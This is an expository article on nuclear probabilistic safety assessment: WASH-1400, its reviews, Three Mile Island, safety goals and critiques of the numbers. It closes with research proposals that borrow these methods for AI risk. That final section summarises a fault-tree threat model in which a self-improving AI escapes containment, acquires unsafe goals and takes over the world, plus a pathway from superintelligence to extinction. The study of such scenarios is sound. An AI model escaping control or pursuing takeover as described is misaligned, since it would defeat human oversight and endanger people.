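# Nuclear probabilistic safety assessment as a template for AI risk models

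## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the three levels of nuclear risk

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which American sources call probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), is a method of estimating what can go wrong in a hazardous plant, how often, and with what consequences. Nuclear engineers developed it for power reactors, whose worst accidents are too rare to measure their frequency by counting. The analyst breaks an accident down into smaller failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators, for which some records exist, and combines their probabilities into an estimate for the whole accident. Researchers have since proposed similar models for the dangers of advanced AI systems, and whether these can work depends partly on what makes the method work for a reactor.

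The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, divides a full risk assessment into three levels in its public guide to the method, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. At Level 1, analysts estimate how often accidents damage the reactor's core, the uranium fuel that produces the heat. At Level 2, they estimate how often radioactive material then escapes from the plant, and how much. Level 3 covers the harm to people and land outside. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number, was the first study to cover all three levels. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on it from 1972 to 1975.

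### Why regulators wanted probabilities

Before 1975, American regulators judged reactors by deterministic analysis. The designer postulated a fixed set of credible accidents, called design-basis accidents, and had to show that the plant's safety features could cope with each one. Regulators counted the loss of outside electric power as credible, for example, but not a meteor strike (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Engineers drew that line by judgement rather than calculation. If all other safety features failed, regulators expected the containment, a nearly leaktight building around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity.

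The nuclear industry had lasting trouble because nobody could say how likely a catastrophe was, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, polled experts and settled on a probability of around one in a million per reactor per year. When Brookhaven updated its report in 1965 for larger reactors, the estimated consequences grew, and the AEC looked for better probabilities to present with them. One contractor had few operating records to work from and could set only a weak upper limit of one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC did not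 publish the update.

In 1966, experts reviewing two large reactors, at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, recognised that a melting core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment as well. Until then, the industry had relied on containment and could, as Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory later put it, treat the consequence of even the worst accident as zero. Afterwards it had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very improbable.

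That argument requires a credible probability, and estimates at the time differed widely. One disputed scenario was a routine disturbance after which the reactor fails to shut down. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

The AEC also had political motives. Critics were demanding its unpublished 1965 figures, and its leaders hoped a probabilistic study would reassure the public. According to Wellock, they expected Rasmussen to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event.

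### How the study combined event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team analysed two plants in detail: Surry 1 in Virginia, a pressurized water reactor, and Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, a boiling water reactor. Each was the largest plant of its type then about to start operating. The team extended the results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running in the United States by about 1980.

The Reactor Safety Study first planned to rely on fault trees, diagrams that Bell Laboratories had devised in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of electric power to the safety systems, and traces it back to the smaller failures that could cause it. In the NRC report's illustration, the safety systems need both alternating current, which supplies the energy, and direct current, which runs the controls. Losing either disables them,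 so an OR gate joins the two losses and the analyst adds their probabilities (0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002). Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators both fail. An AND gate joins those two failures, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if the failures are independent. The tree continues downward until it reaches components and human actions for which failure data exist.

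Fault trees gave good estimates for a single system but worked poorly for accidents in which several systems interact, so the team added event trees for those accidents. An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, such as the break of a large pipe, and splits at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. If four safeguards follow the break (electric power, emergency cooling, removal of radioactivity, containment), there are 2⁴ = 16 paths. Many make no physical sense. For example, emergency cooling cannot run without power, so the tree needs no further splits once power has failed, and that alone removes about half of the paths. The probability of each remaining path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on what has already happened. Most of these probabilities come from the fault trees.

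Reactors had not run long enough to provide most of the component failure rates, so the team used data from fossil-fuelled power stations, chemical plants and other industry. It gave each rate a range, usually spanning a factor of 10 or 100. It then used Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing random values from these ranges, to find the spread in the final result. Two safety systems had enough operating experience to check the predictions, which agreed with it to within about a factor of two. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it tests the failure rates of only two systems and does not directly test the core melt estimates.

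The most uncertain part of the work was common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because both were maintained incorrectly in the same way. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of both failing. Rasmussen's team looked for shared causes at every stage and found some in the plant's layout. At Surry, two reactors shared a backup diesel generator that could serve only one of them after a loss of outside power.

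Elsewhere the team had no data on dependence and had to choose a figure. For an earthquake at the strength the plant was designed to survive, it gave each safety system one chance in 1,000 of failing. Two such systems would both fail one time in a million if their failures were independent, and one time in 1,000 if their failures were completely dependent. The team took the geometric midpoint, about 3 in 100,000, and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 in either direction.

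### What the study found

The NRC's Reactor Safety Study estimated the frequency of core melt at about 50 per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Rasmussen's team thought the true value would almost certainly not exceed 300 per million. The central estimate is an average of the figures for two plants, 60 per million for Surry and 30 per million for Peach Bottom. For Peach Bottom's most frequent class of core-melt release, the team gave a median of 20 per million and a 90% range of 5 to 80 per million. Reviewers in 1978 judged the study's uncertainty ranges too narrow.

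The core-melt estimate was much higher than the AEC had expected. The 1974 draft had already put the chance at one in 17,000, which, by Wellock's account, ended regulators' belief that it was one in a million. The high estimate is some evidence of the team's independence, since its sponsors had wanted reassurance. The sponsors did get reassurance about consequences, because the team predicted that most core melts would kill nobody within the first year.

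The ranking of causes was also unexpected, because deterministic analysis had concentrated on the break of the largest pipe. At Surry, the team estimated that a break more than six inches across would happen about once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a leak between half an inch and two inches across ten times as often. Emergency cooling was not much more reliable for small leaks than for large ones, so in the model small leaks caused about 20 core melts per million reactor-years and the largest breaks about 3.

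At Peach Bottom, the main source of core-melt risk was transients, which are events that require the reactor to shut down, including ordinary loss of outside power. Fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and cooling systems must remove it. The team counted about ten shutdowns a year and gave the heat-removal systems a 1.6 in a million chance of failing each time. Multiplying these gives about 2 in 100,000 per year, more than half of the plant's core-melt frequency. Human error, testing and maintenance were important contributors to the failure probabilities of roughly half the safety systems at the two plants. In 1979, a small loss of coolant combined with operator mistakes partly melted the core at Three Mile Island.

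The trees also exposed a weakness at Surry that was cheap to fix. Two valves in series separated the reactor's high-pressure coolant from a low-pressure emergency system with piping outside the containment. Operators could not detect the failure of one of the valves, and if the other then ruptured, coolant and radioactivity could escape through that piping. The team estimated that this would happen about 4 times per million reactor-years, which made it the leading cause of large releases from the plant. The team calculated that testing each valve monthly would cut the frequency about twentyfold.

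The team conceded that nobody could prove the trees complete, but argued that a serious omission was unlikely because a large release requires melted fuel, and engineers knew how fuel can overheat. The team also left sabotage out of its calculations because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability that someone would attack any target. It still judged successful sabotage improbable, based on plant security and the difficulty of the task, but had no frequency estimate to support that judgement.

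### The three levels as one calculation

Later assessments keep this structure. The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* describes a newer full-scale assessment in which the output of each level becomes the conditional input of the next.

Level 1 takes as its input a list of initiating events with their yearly frequencies, together with the event trees and fault trees. Its main output is the core damage frequency:

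Core damage frequency = Σᵢ fᵢ × P(core damage | i)

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of initiating event i, and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of core damage given event i is the sum of the probabilities of all paths in that event's tree that end in core damage. At Surry, for example, outside power failed about 0.2 times a year, the backup cooling system then failed 1.5 times in 10,000, and crews failed to restore power in time in one case out of five. Multiplying the three gives one term of the total, about 6 core melts per million years.

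Level 2 begins with the damaged core. Analysts sort the core-damage accidents into plant damage states, groups of accidents alike enough to treat together. They then use experiments and computer models of molten fuel, steam and hydrogen to estimate how the containment responds. The output is a set of release categories, each a group of releases alike in size, timing and composition, with a frequency for each one:

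Frequency of release category k = Σⱼ dⱼ × P(k | j)

The symbol dⱼ stands for the yearly frequency of plant damage state j, and these frequencies add up to the core damage frequency. Rasmussen's team had to deal with about 1,000 core-melt sequences. For Surry, the team reduced the sequences to 38 cases that differed in timing or physical processes and ran each case through a computer model of radioactivity inside the containment. It then condensed the results into nine release categories. The core melts in seven of these categories.

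Level 3 combines each release with the conditions outside the plant. Its output is the frequency of harm above a given size x, such as more than 100 deaths:

Frequency of harm above x = Σₖ rₖ × P(harm above x | k)

In this formula, rₖ is the yearly frequency of release category k. To find the second factor, analysts run the release through many combinations of weather, exposed population and evacuation, and add up the probabilities of the combinations in which the harm exceeds x. The 1975 team calculated 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. It drew 90 weather samples from hourly records at each typical site, took population figures from the census, and based its evacuation model on data from non-nuclear emergencies. It estimated that accidents killing 100 people or more within a year would occur about once in 10 million reactor-years. Its worst case, 3,300 such deaths,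 had an estimated frequency of about once in a billion reactor-years, because it required the largest release, the worst weather and wind toward a densely populated area together.

Multiplying these factors assumes that they are independent. The team defended this assumption for weather by arguing that a storm violent enough to cause an accident would also disperse the radioactivity quickly. This argument does not cover evacuation, because an earthquake that damaged a plant could also block the roads around it. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, uncertainty grows from level to level because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well and the behaviour of a damaged core and its containment less well, and they know very little about what the wind will be on the day of an accident.

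### What each group has to carry

The formulas also depend on grouping accidents well. The factor P(k | j) assigns the same probability to every accident in plant damage state j, which is correct only if nothing else in an accident's history affects the release once its state is known. For example, two accidents at Surry can begin with the same loss of power and melt the core in the same way. If crews restore power within about one to three hours, the systems that protect the containment can run, and the release is probably small. If they do not, the containment ruptures under pressure in about 60% of cases, and the release is one of the largest. The plant damage state must therefore record whether power has returned, as well as that the core melted after a loss of power.

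Release categories need the same care because Level 3 analysts cannot go back to find out how the containment failed. The 1975 categories record the time, duration, height and heat of the release, the warning time for evacuation, and the fraction released of each of eight groups of radioactive elements. The need for these details is clear from four of the categories, including two with similar release quantities. PWR stands for pressurized water reactor and BWR for boiling water reactor.

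| Category | How the containment fails | Frequency per million reactor-years | Hours until release | Hours of warning | Share of core's caesium released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWR 1 | Steam explosion | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1 | 40% |
| PWR 2 | Mainly hydrogen burning or steam pressure | 8 | 2.5 | 1 | 50% |
| PWR 7 | Molten core melts through the floor | 40 | 10 | 1 | 0.001% |
| BWR 2 | Excess pressure, before the core melts | 6 | 30 | 2 | 50% |

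PWR 2 and BWR 2 release the same share of the core's caesium, but the BWR 2 release starts more than a day later, with twice the warning time, so more people could leave in time. PWR 7, the most frequent core-melt category at Surry, releases about 50,000 times less caesium than PWR 2. Core damage frequency alone is therefore a poor measure of danger to the public.

### An invented example

The following plant and all its numbers are invented. An initiating event occurs 0.1 times a year. Two cooling trains, each able to protect the core alone, stand ready to respond, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the core damage frequency is

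0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that 10% of each train's failures have a common cause that disables both. Each train's failure probability of 0.01 then splits into 0.009 for its own failures and 0.001 for the shared ones. Both trains fail together with a probability of about 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081, and the core damage frequency becomes

0.1 × 0.001081 = 0.0001081 per year, or about 1.08 in 10,000.

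This is almost eleven times the first answer, although neither train has become less reliable. If the common cause disables all three trains, adding a third identical train would reduce the frequency only from 1.08 to about 1.00 in 10,000. A calculation that assumed independence would show a hundredfold reduction.

At Level 2, if containment fails in one core-damage accident out of ten, releases occur about 1.08 times per 100,000 years. At Level 3, if the wind blows toward a nearby town in one release out of five, the plume reaches the town about 2.2 times per million years.

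A different common cause can change this result without changing the Level 1 result. Suppose the shared failure is a loss of electric power, which also stops the sprays that protect the containment, so containment fails in half of those accidents instead of one in ten. The core damage frequency is still 1.08 in 10,000, but the plume now reaches the town about 10 times per million years. An analyst who put all the core-damage accidents into one plant damage state and kept the one-in-ten figure for containment would underestimate the danger to the town almost fivefold.

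## How nuclear risk estimates fared, 1978 to 2026

When the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, it announced that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, complained in 1977 that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC then appointed seven experts to review the study under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

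### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the combination of event trees and fault trees sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely. They credited the study with mapping many accident sequences and with the first systematic calculation of harms other than early deaths, such as cancers and contaminated land.

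They objected that the failure data were often thin, that some of the statistical methods were wrong, and that readers could hardly follow a calculation through the report, which made outside review difficult. They also said the executive summary, by far the most widely read part, understated both the possible consequences and the uncertainty.

The reviewers found errors in both directions in the estimate of core-melt frequency. Weak treatment of common-cause failure probably made the estimate too low. But the study would tend to overestimate the frequency by giving operators no credit for improvising, such as the emergency repairs they made to shut the reactor down safely during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The reviewers had no way to weigh these errors against each other, so they declined to say whether the estimate was high or low and were certain only that its error bands were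 too narrow.

They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. They argued that no set of trees can be mathematically complete, so an analyst has to show that whatever is missing adds little to the risk.

The contractor Science Applications, Inc. defended the estimate. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, but conceded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

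The NRC withdrew less than the newspapers reported. *The New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", but the NRC withdrew only its endorsement of the executive summary, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress on 18 January (Hendrie, 1979). In the same statement, the NRC said that it did not regard the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable, and it supported wider use of PSA in regulation. In reply to a letter written on 23 January, the NRC denied that it had withdrawn support for the study.

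Under their instructions, staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They could estimate absolute failure probabilities only where they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a pump stopped in the secondary cooling system of Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. As Bartel recounts, the backup pumps failed because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened to lower the rising pressure and then stuck open, while the control panel showed it as closed. Coolant escaped for more than an hour, operators shut down pumps needed to cool the core, and part of the fuel melted.

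The Three Mile Island accident was of a type the 1975 study had emphasized, a small loss of coolant made worse by human error. The containment held, as the study had predicted for most core melts, and little radiation reached the public. But the study did not include the exact sequence. Its trees for Surry contained no path in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed, and Three Mile Island's pressurized water reactor had a different design from Surry's.

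Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC, in its research and regulation, still gave too little attention to small leaks, transients and human error. The study had given a useful warning about the kind of accident to prepare for, but the NRC had been slow to act on it.

### Safety goals and the 1990 study

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that limit the risk of death to people living near a plant. A reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of dying in other accidents, and plant operation no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer. *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants* (Kim and Kim, 2018) gives these limits as about 5 in 10 million per year for prompt death and 2 in a million per year for fatal cancer.

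The NRC then replaced the Reactor Safety Study's estimates with those in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, which covered five American plants. The agency had issued drafts in 1987 and 1989 and put them through the extensive peer review that the earlier study had lacked. Where data and computer models were not enough to answer a question, such as how much hydrogen a melting core produces, the team used expert elicitation, a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists. Each expert gave a probability distribution and the reasoning behind it. According to the NRC's record of the expert panels, project staff wrote up the answers, had the experts check them, and combined the distributions into one.

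*Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, a paper from the laboratories that worked on the study, ranks expert elicitation among the study's main contributions. Elicitation lets a reviewer see who made the judgement behind a number and why, but it does not show that the judgement is right.

The analysts found lower risks than the 1975 team had, although the overall results were similar. According to the NRC, their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges for core damage frequency still spanned a factor of 10 to 100 at each plant. Station blackout, the loss of all AC power, contributed to the core damage frequency at all five plants. Other leading causes differed widely from plant to plant.

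The 1990 results also allowed regulators to check the safety goals without a Level 3 study of every plant. The NRC uses two stand-ins: core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release, meaning one that comes before people nearby can protect themselves, no more than once in 100,000. Kim and Kim set out the arithmetic that connects these figures to the goals:

Prompt death within one mile: 0.00001 × 0.03 = 3 in 10 million per year

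Cancer death within ten miles: 0.0001 × 0.004 = 4 in 10 million per year

The factors 0.03 and 0.004 are the highest probabilities of death that the NRC found in its 1990 study, the first given a large early release and the second given core damage. Both results fall below the goals. The stand-ins are valid only for plants and sites where these factors hold, and they do not limit land contamination. In its 1986 policy, the NRC had also suggested a limit of one large release per million reactor-years, but in 1993 its staff recommended that it stop trying to define such a release, because the limit was stricter than the health goals required.

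### Which targets bind

In 1995 the NRC called for more use of PSA in all its regulatory work, to complement deterministic analysis. In 1998 it published guidance on using PSA to judge proposed changes at a plant. Several other countries follow similar rules. South Korea, for instance, refuses a change that would raise the core damage frequency by more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

Most countries with reactors also have targets for the total risk, but few have the force of law. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty national organisations, in which only Switzerland's core damage figures come from a law. Elsewhere regulators or plant operators set the numbers, some as limits and others as objectives that guide decisions.

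| Country | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large or large early release, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, existing plants | 1 in 10,000 (legal limit); 1 in 100,000 (legal objective) | 1 in 1 million (regulator's objective) |
| Hungary, existing plants | 1 in 10,000 (regulator's limit) | 1 in 100,000 (regulator's limit) |
| Finland, new plants | 1 in 100,000 (regulator's limit) | 1 in 2 million (regulator's limit) |
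| Canada, existing plants | 1 in 10,000 (operators' limit) | 1 in 1 million (operators' objective) |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 (regulator's objective) | 1 in 1 million (regulator's objective) |
| United States | 1 in 10,000 (regulator's objective) | 1 in 100,000 (regulator's objective) |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain | None from the regulator | None from the regulator |

The release figures are not fully comparable. Finland and Japan count any release above 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a threshold chosen to avoid long-term relocation, while the United States counts only releases that are both large and early.

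A few countries set targets at Level 3. British regulators want the frequency of an accident killing 100 people to be below 1 in 100,000 per year for a whole site, and generally stop pressing for improvements once it is below 1 in 10 million. The Dutch limit on the annual frequency of an accident killing *n* people is 1 in 1,000 divided by *n*², which for 100 deaths also comes to 1 in 10 million.

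### The international guides and the scarcity of Level 3

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes a guide for each of the first two levels of probabilistic safety assessment. SSG-3 (Rev. 1) covers Level 1, up to the frequency of fuel damage. IAEA's *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2025), or SSG-4 (Rev. 1), covers the steps from plant damage states to release categories. It recommends adding the condition of the containment systems where the Level 1 analysis left it out, and it has chapters on spent fuel pools and on sites with several reactors. Its recommendations do not bind governments, although many countries have written IAEA standards into their own rules.

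According to the IAEA, analysts have carried out Level 1 and Level 2 assessments for almost all the world's nuclear power plants, but Level 3 assessments for only some plants in some countries. Much of the difference arises because regulators whose criteria concern core damage and releases have little need to model weather, evacuation and cancer, which takes a great deal of work and adds uncertainty. Interest in Level 3 assessments has grown recently because their measures can cover a whole site and apply to new types of reactor. Gordon and colleagues report that the NRC has adopted a licensing approach based on these measures.

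The NRC is trying to update the 1990 work for one complete site through its Level 3 PRA Project. The project covers accidents during low power and shutdown, accidents involving several reactors, and stored spent fuel. The NRC also wants to learn whether new Level 3 studies are feasible and what they cost. Its description of the project, last revised in September 2025, contains no risk estimates or completion date.

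### Core-damage accidents against reactor-years

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared typical PSA results with the world's experience up to 2011. They counted Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, which makes three accidents, or five damaged cores if each of the three at Fukushima counts separately. Reactors had by then run for a total of 10,000 to 15,000 years. The lowest and highest rates are therefore:

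3 accidents ÷ 15,000 reactor-years = 2 per 10,000 reactor-years

5 cores ÷ 10,000 reactor-years = 5 per 10,000 reactor-years

Typical PSA results for light-water reactors, the most common kind, range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The observed rate is two to five times the top of that range and 20 to 50 times the bottom. The gap is wider for releases. Sornette and colleagues estimated that a typical frequency of 1 in 100,000 would have produced about 0.1 large releases, but they counted two to four.

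With so few accidents, chance could explain part of the difference. If accidents occur independently at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the probability of three or more in 15,000 reactor-years is about 19%. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it is about 1 in 2,000. The record is therefore compatible with the high end of the PSA range as an average for all reactors, but hardly with the low end. It also counts against Science Applications' defence of the 1975 study. A core-melt frequency 12 times lower than the study's would be about 4 per million reactor-years, or 0.06 expected accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. Accident-free operation since 2011 lowers the observed rate only slowly. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would still be 1.5 per 10,000.

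This world average cannot refute a PSA result, because the result applies to one particular plant and the average mixes reactors that have little in common. Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment, and operators everywhere changed their plants after each accident. Analysts put the core damage frequency of the new European reactor in Finland at 2 per million reactor-years. Experience cannot confirm that figure either, because 400 reactors with that frequency would have one core-damage accident every 1,250 years on average.

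Fukushima also weakens the reply because the design's age was not the only problem. Emergency power worked after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled it and other vital systems, so three cores melted from a single cause. Analysts had traditionally modelled each reactor separately, and Gordon and colleagues note that most safety targets still apply to single reactors.

Suppose that a flood strikes a site with three reactors once in 10,000 years and melts all three cores. A separate model of each reactor would give a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, which is correct for that reactor. Someone who treated the three results as independent would put the chance of all three cores melting in the same year at 1 in a trillion, when it is 1 in 10,000. The separate models would also leave out the combined radioactive release and the strain on crews handling three accidents at once.

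### Two critiques of the numbers

Because three accidents are too few for firm statistics, Sornette and colleagues also looked at smaller events. They used a database of 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a power law:

P(loss ≥ S) = C / S^0.7

Here S is the size of the loss and C is a constant. Under this law, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare, and the few largest accidents account for most of the average loss. The curve from the 1975 study falls much faster and underestimates the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

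They suggest that the cause is how accidents escalate. In their simple model, an accident moves from one stage to the next with probability β, and the added damage grows by a factor Λ each time. The 1975 curve fits β = 0.90 and Λ = 1.05, while the recorded losses fit β = 0.95 and Λ = 1.10. The exponent in the power law is roughly |ln β| / ln Λ, so these small changes reduce it from about 2.2 to 0.5 and make very large losses far more common. The model shows how sensitive estimates of extreme losses are to small errors, but a good fit does not prove that real accidents escalate this way.

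The data are also weak. The database draws partly on press reports and mixes power reactors with other nuclear facilities, and Sornette and colleagues themselves warn against basing policy on it. They compared periods to address the criticism that they had mixed old and new plants. Incidents fell from 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to slightly more than 2 a year after Chernobyl, but the share that became very costly did not change detectably.

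Lochbaum's *Failing the Grade* (2000) examines the assumptions in the risk assessments that American plant owners prepared after an NRC request in 1988. Lochbaum was a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry. The assessments assumed that plants always met safety requirements, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year. They also assumed sound design and no damage from ageing, and they left out spent fuel. All these assumptions make the estimates too low.

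Lochbaum's comparisons of similar plants are harder to dismiss. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri share one standard design, but Callaway's analysts rated some events 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core than Wolf Creek's did. The owner of Watts Bar in Tennessee first calculated an accident frequency about 13 times that of its sister plant, Sequoyah, and later revised this to twice Sequoyah's. Such large differences between near-identical plants suggest that the analysts' choices affected the results at least as much as the machinery did. Lochbaum blamed the lack of minimum standards. The NRC has since addressed part of his criticism by issuing guidance on the technical adequacy of PSAs in 2004 and including spent fuel in its Level 3 project.

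### Finding weak points and certifying a level of risk

Engineers use PSA to find a plant's weak points and to certify that core damage will occur less than once in 100,000 years. These uses need different evidence. Finding weak points requires a roughly correct ranking of causes, while certification requires an accurate total that includes accidents nobody thought of.

The record supports the first use much better. In 1975, Rasmussen's team identified small leaks, human error and station blackout as important, and all three featured in later accidents. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequence. Regulators were slower to act, and the NRC did not issue a rule on station blackout until 1988. Robert Bernero of the NRC blamed this kind of delay on a preoccupation with the other use. According to Lochbaum, he said in 1983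 that the nuclear community "got hung up on the safety-goal application" at the expense of risk management, which had anticipated an accident like Three Mile Island.

Ranking works best within one plant and one model, where many errors affect both sides of a comparison equally. A comparison means little when different teams have made different assumptions, as the results for Wolf Creek and Callaway show.

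In 1978 Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist and one of Lewis's reviewers, accepted the method but doubted that it could give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience. That limit is now somewhere around 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, but his doubt still applies to estimates of absolute risk. The accident record gives some support to an estimate near the limit, while estimates of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million depend on the model alone. Sornette and colleagues observe that specialists have long regarded PSA less as a measure of the true risk than as a common basis for regulators, designers and operators to discuss safety.

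## Proposals to borrow the methods for AI, 2017 to mid-2025

Like reactor engineers before 1975, researchers who study AI catastrophes have no record of the accident they fear. From 2017 onward, several of them tried to adapt the engineers' methods but disagreed about which ones suit AI.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016; published in a journal in 2017) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In this scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. The AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, a process called takeoff, then gains enough advantage over humanity to dominate the world and uses that advantage to cause a catastrophe.

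The tree has two main branches joined by an AND gate, and each branch has three conditions. All six must hold for the catastrophe to occur:

- **The AI gains the advantage.** Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, people build a seed AI, and containment fails.
- **The AI acts unsafely.** Human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it.

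Some of these conditions have trees of their own. For example, people could build a seed AI by designing a new one or by copying a human brain into software, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model. The tree for unsafe goals has 30 endpoints because it combines three approaches to safety, five ways for each to fail, and two periods in which the failure could happen.

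Barrett and Baum treated each event in the tree as either true or false and assigned no probabilities, because they thought rigorous estimates would need much more research. They still expected the tree to help people discuss the risk and see where to intervene, and they marked where measures such as research review boards would have an effect.

Barrett and Baum did not know the logic in some places, so they labelled those gates "AND/OR?". One of these gates joins the safety measures built in before takeoff to those taken during it. If either group is enough to make the AI's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when both groups fail, and the gate is an AND. If safety requires both groups, the goals are unsafe when either fails, and the gate is an OR. Suppose each group fails independently with an invented probability of 0.3. The probability of unsafe goals is then 0.09 with an AND gate and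 0.51 with an OR gate, almost six times as much. Barrett and Baum suggested assigning a probability to each possible combination of gates.

Anyone who added probabilities would also have to account for dependence between the branches. A fast takeoff leaves people no time to intervene, so it defeats both some forms of containment and any plan to train the AI toward safe goals as it develops. Takeoff speed therefore acts like a common-cause failure across both main branches, and multiplying six separately estimated probabilities could greatly underestimate the risk.

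The tree's probabilities would also mean something different from a reactor model's. A pipe breaks with some frequency, but superintelligence through self-improvement is either possible or not, so a probability for it can only express how unsure people are. Barrett and Baum deliberately left open what counts as a major catastrophe, so the tree has a single outcome and no scale of harm.

Few researchers built on this kind of model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar scenario in three steps, from a superintelligent AI through bioweapons and drones to human extinction. It places the main safeguards early, such as halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. It gives this as the reason work on sudden loss of control tends to include few concrete risk models.

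### Koessler and Schuett's review of techniques

Barrett and Baum recommended both fault trees and event trees in a second 2017 paper. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, replied that these trees may be too simplistic on their own to give much insight into catastrophic AI risks. They reviewed techniques from other industries for companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

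In their review, Koessler and Schuett describe ten separate techniques and suggest how companies could use each one. They set aside the main techniques engineers use to build a PSA. The review does not propose a staged, nuclear-style model of AI risk, though people often link it to that idea.

They began their search with IEC 31010:2019, an international standard on risk assessment techniques. They added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories by reading guidelines and textbooks and consulting risk managers. This produced a list of more than 100 techniques. They then excluded those that cover only business risks, neglect rare but extreme events, or aim to ensure that people perform routine tasks reliably, along with many from hardware reliability engineering. Among the rest, they preferred techniques that can handle complex interactions, combine different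 people's views, and clarify future developments.

| Step | Technique | What a company does | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and looks for risks in them | Recommended |
| Identify risks | Fishbone method | Works backward from a risk to its sources | Recommended |
| Identify risks | Typologies and taxonomies | Sorts risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
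| Analyse risks | Causal mapping | Draws how events influence one another | Recommended |
| Analyse risks | Delphi technique | Collects expert forecasts over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Analyse risks | Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how each event changes the likelihood of the others | Encouraged |
| Analyse risks | Bow tie analysis | Maps the causes, consequences and controls of one event | Recommended |
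| Analyse risks | System-theoretic process analysis | Looks for ways in which controls can fail to work as intended | Encouraged |
| Evaluate risks | Checklists | Asks standard questions before frequent decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluate risks | Risk matrices | Ranks risks by consequence and likelihood | Strongly recommended |

Koessler and Schuett's appendix of excluded techniques contains five that nuclear analysts use. They excluded event trees and fault trees because they regarded these as hardware techniques that reduce a risk to binary events and linear chains of causes. They argued that AI risks involve technical, economic and political events that influence one another.

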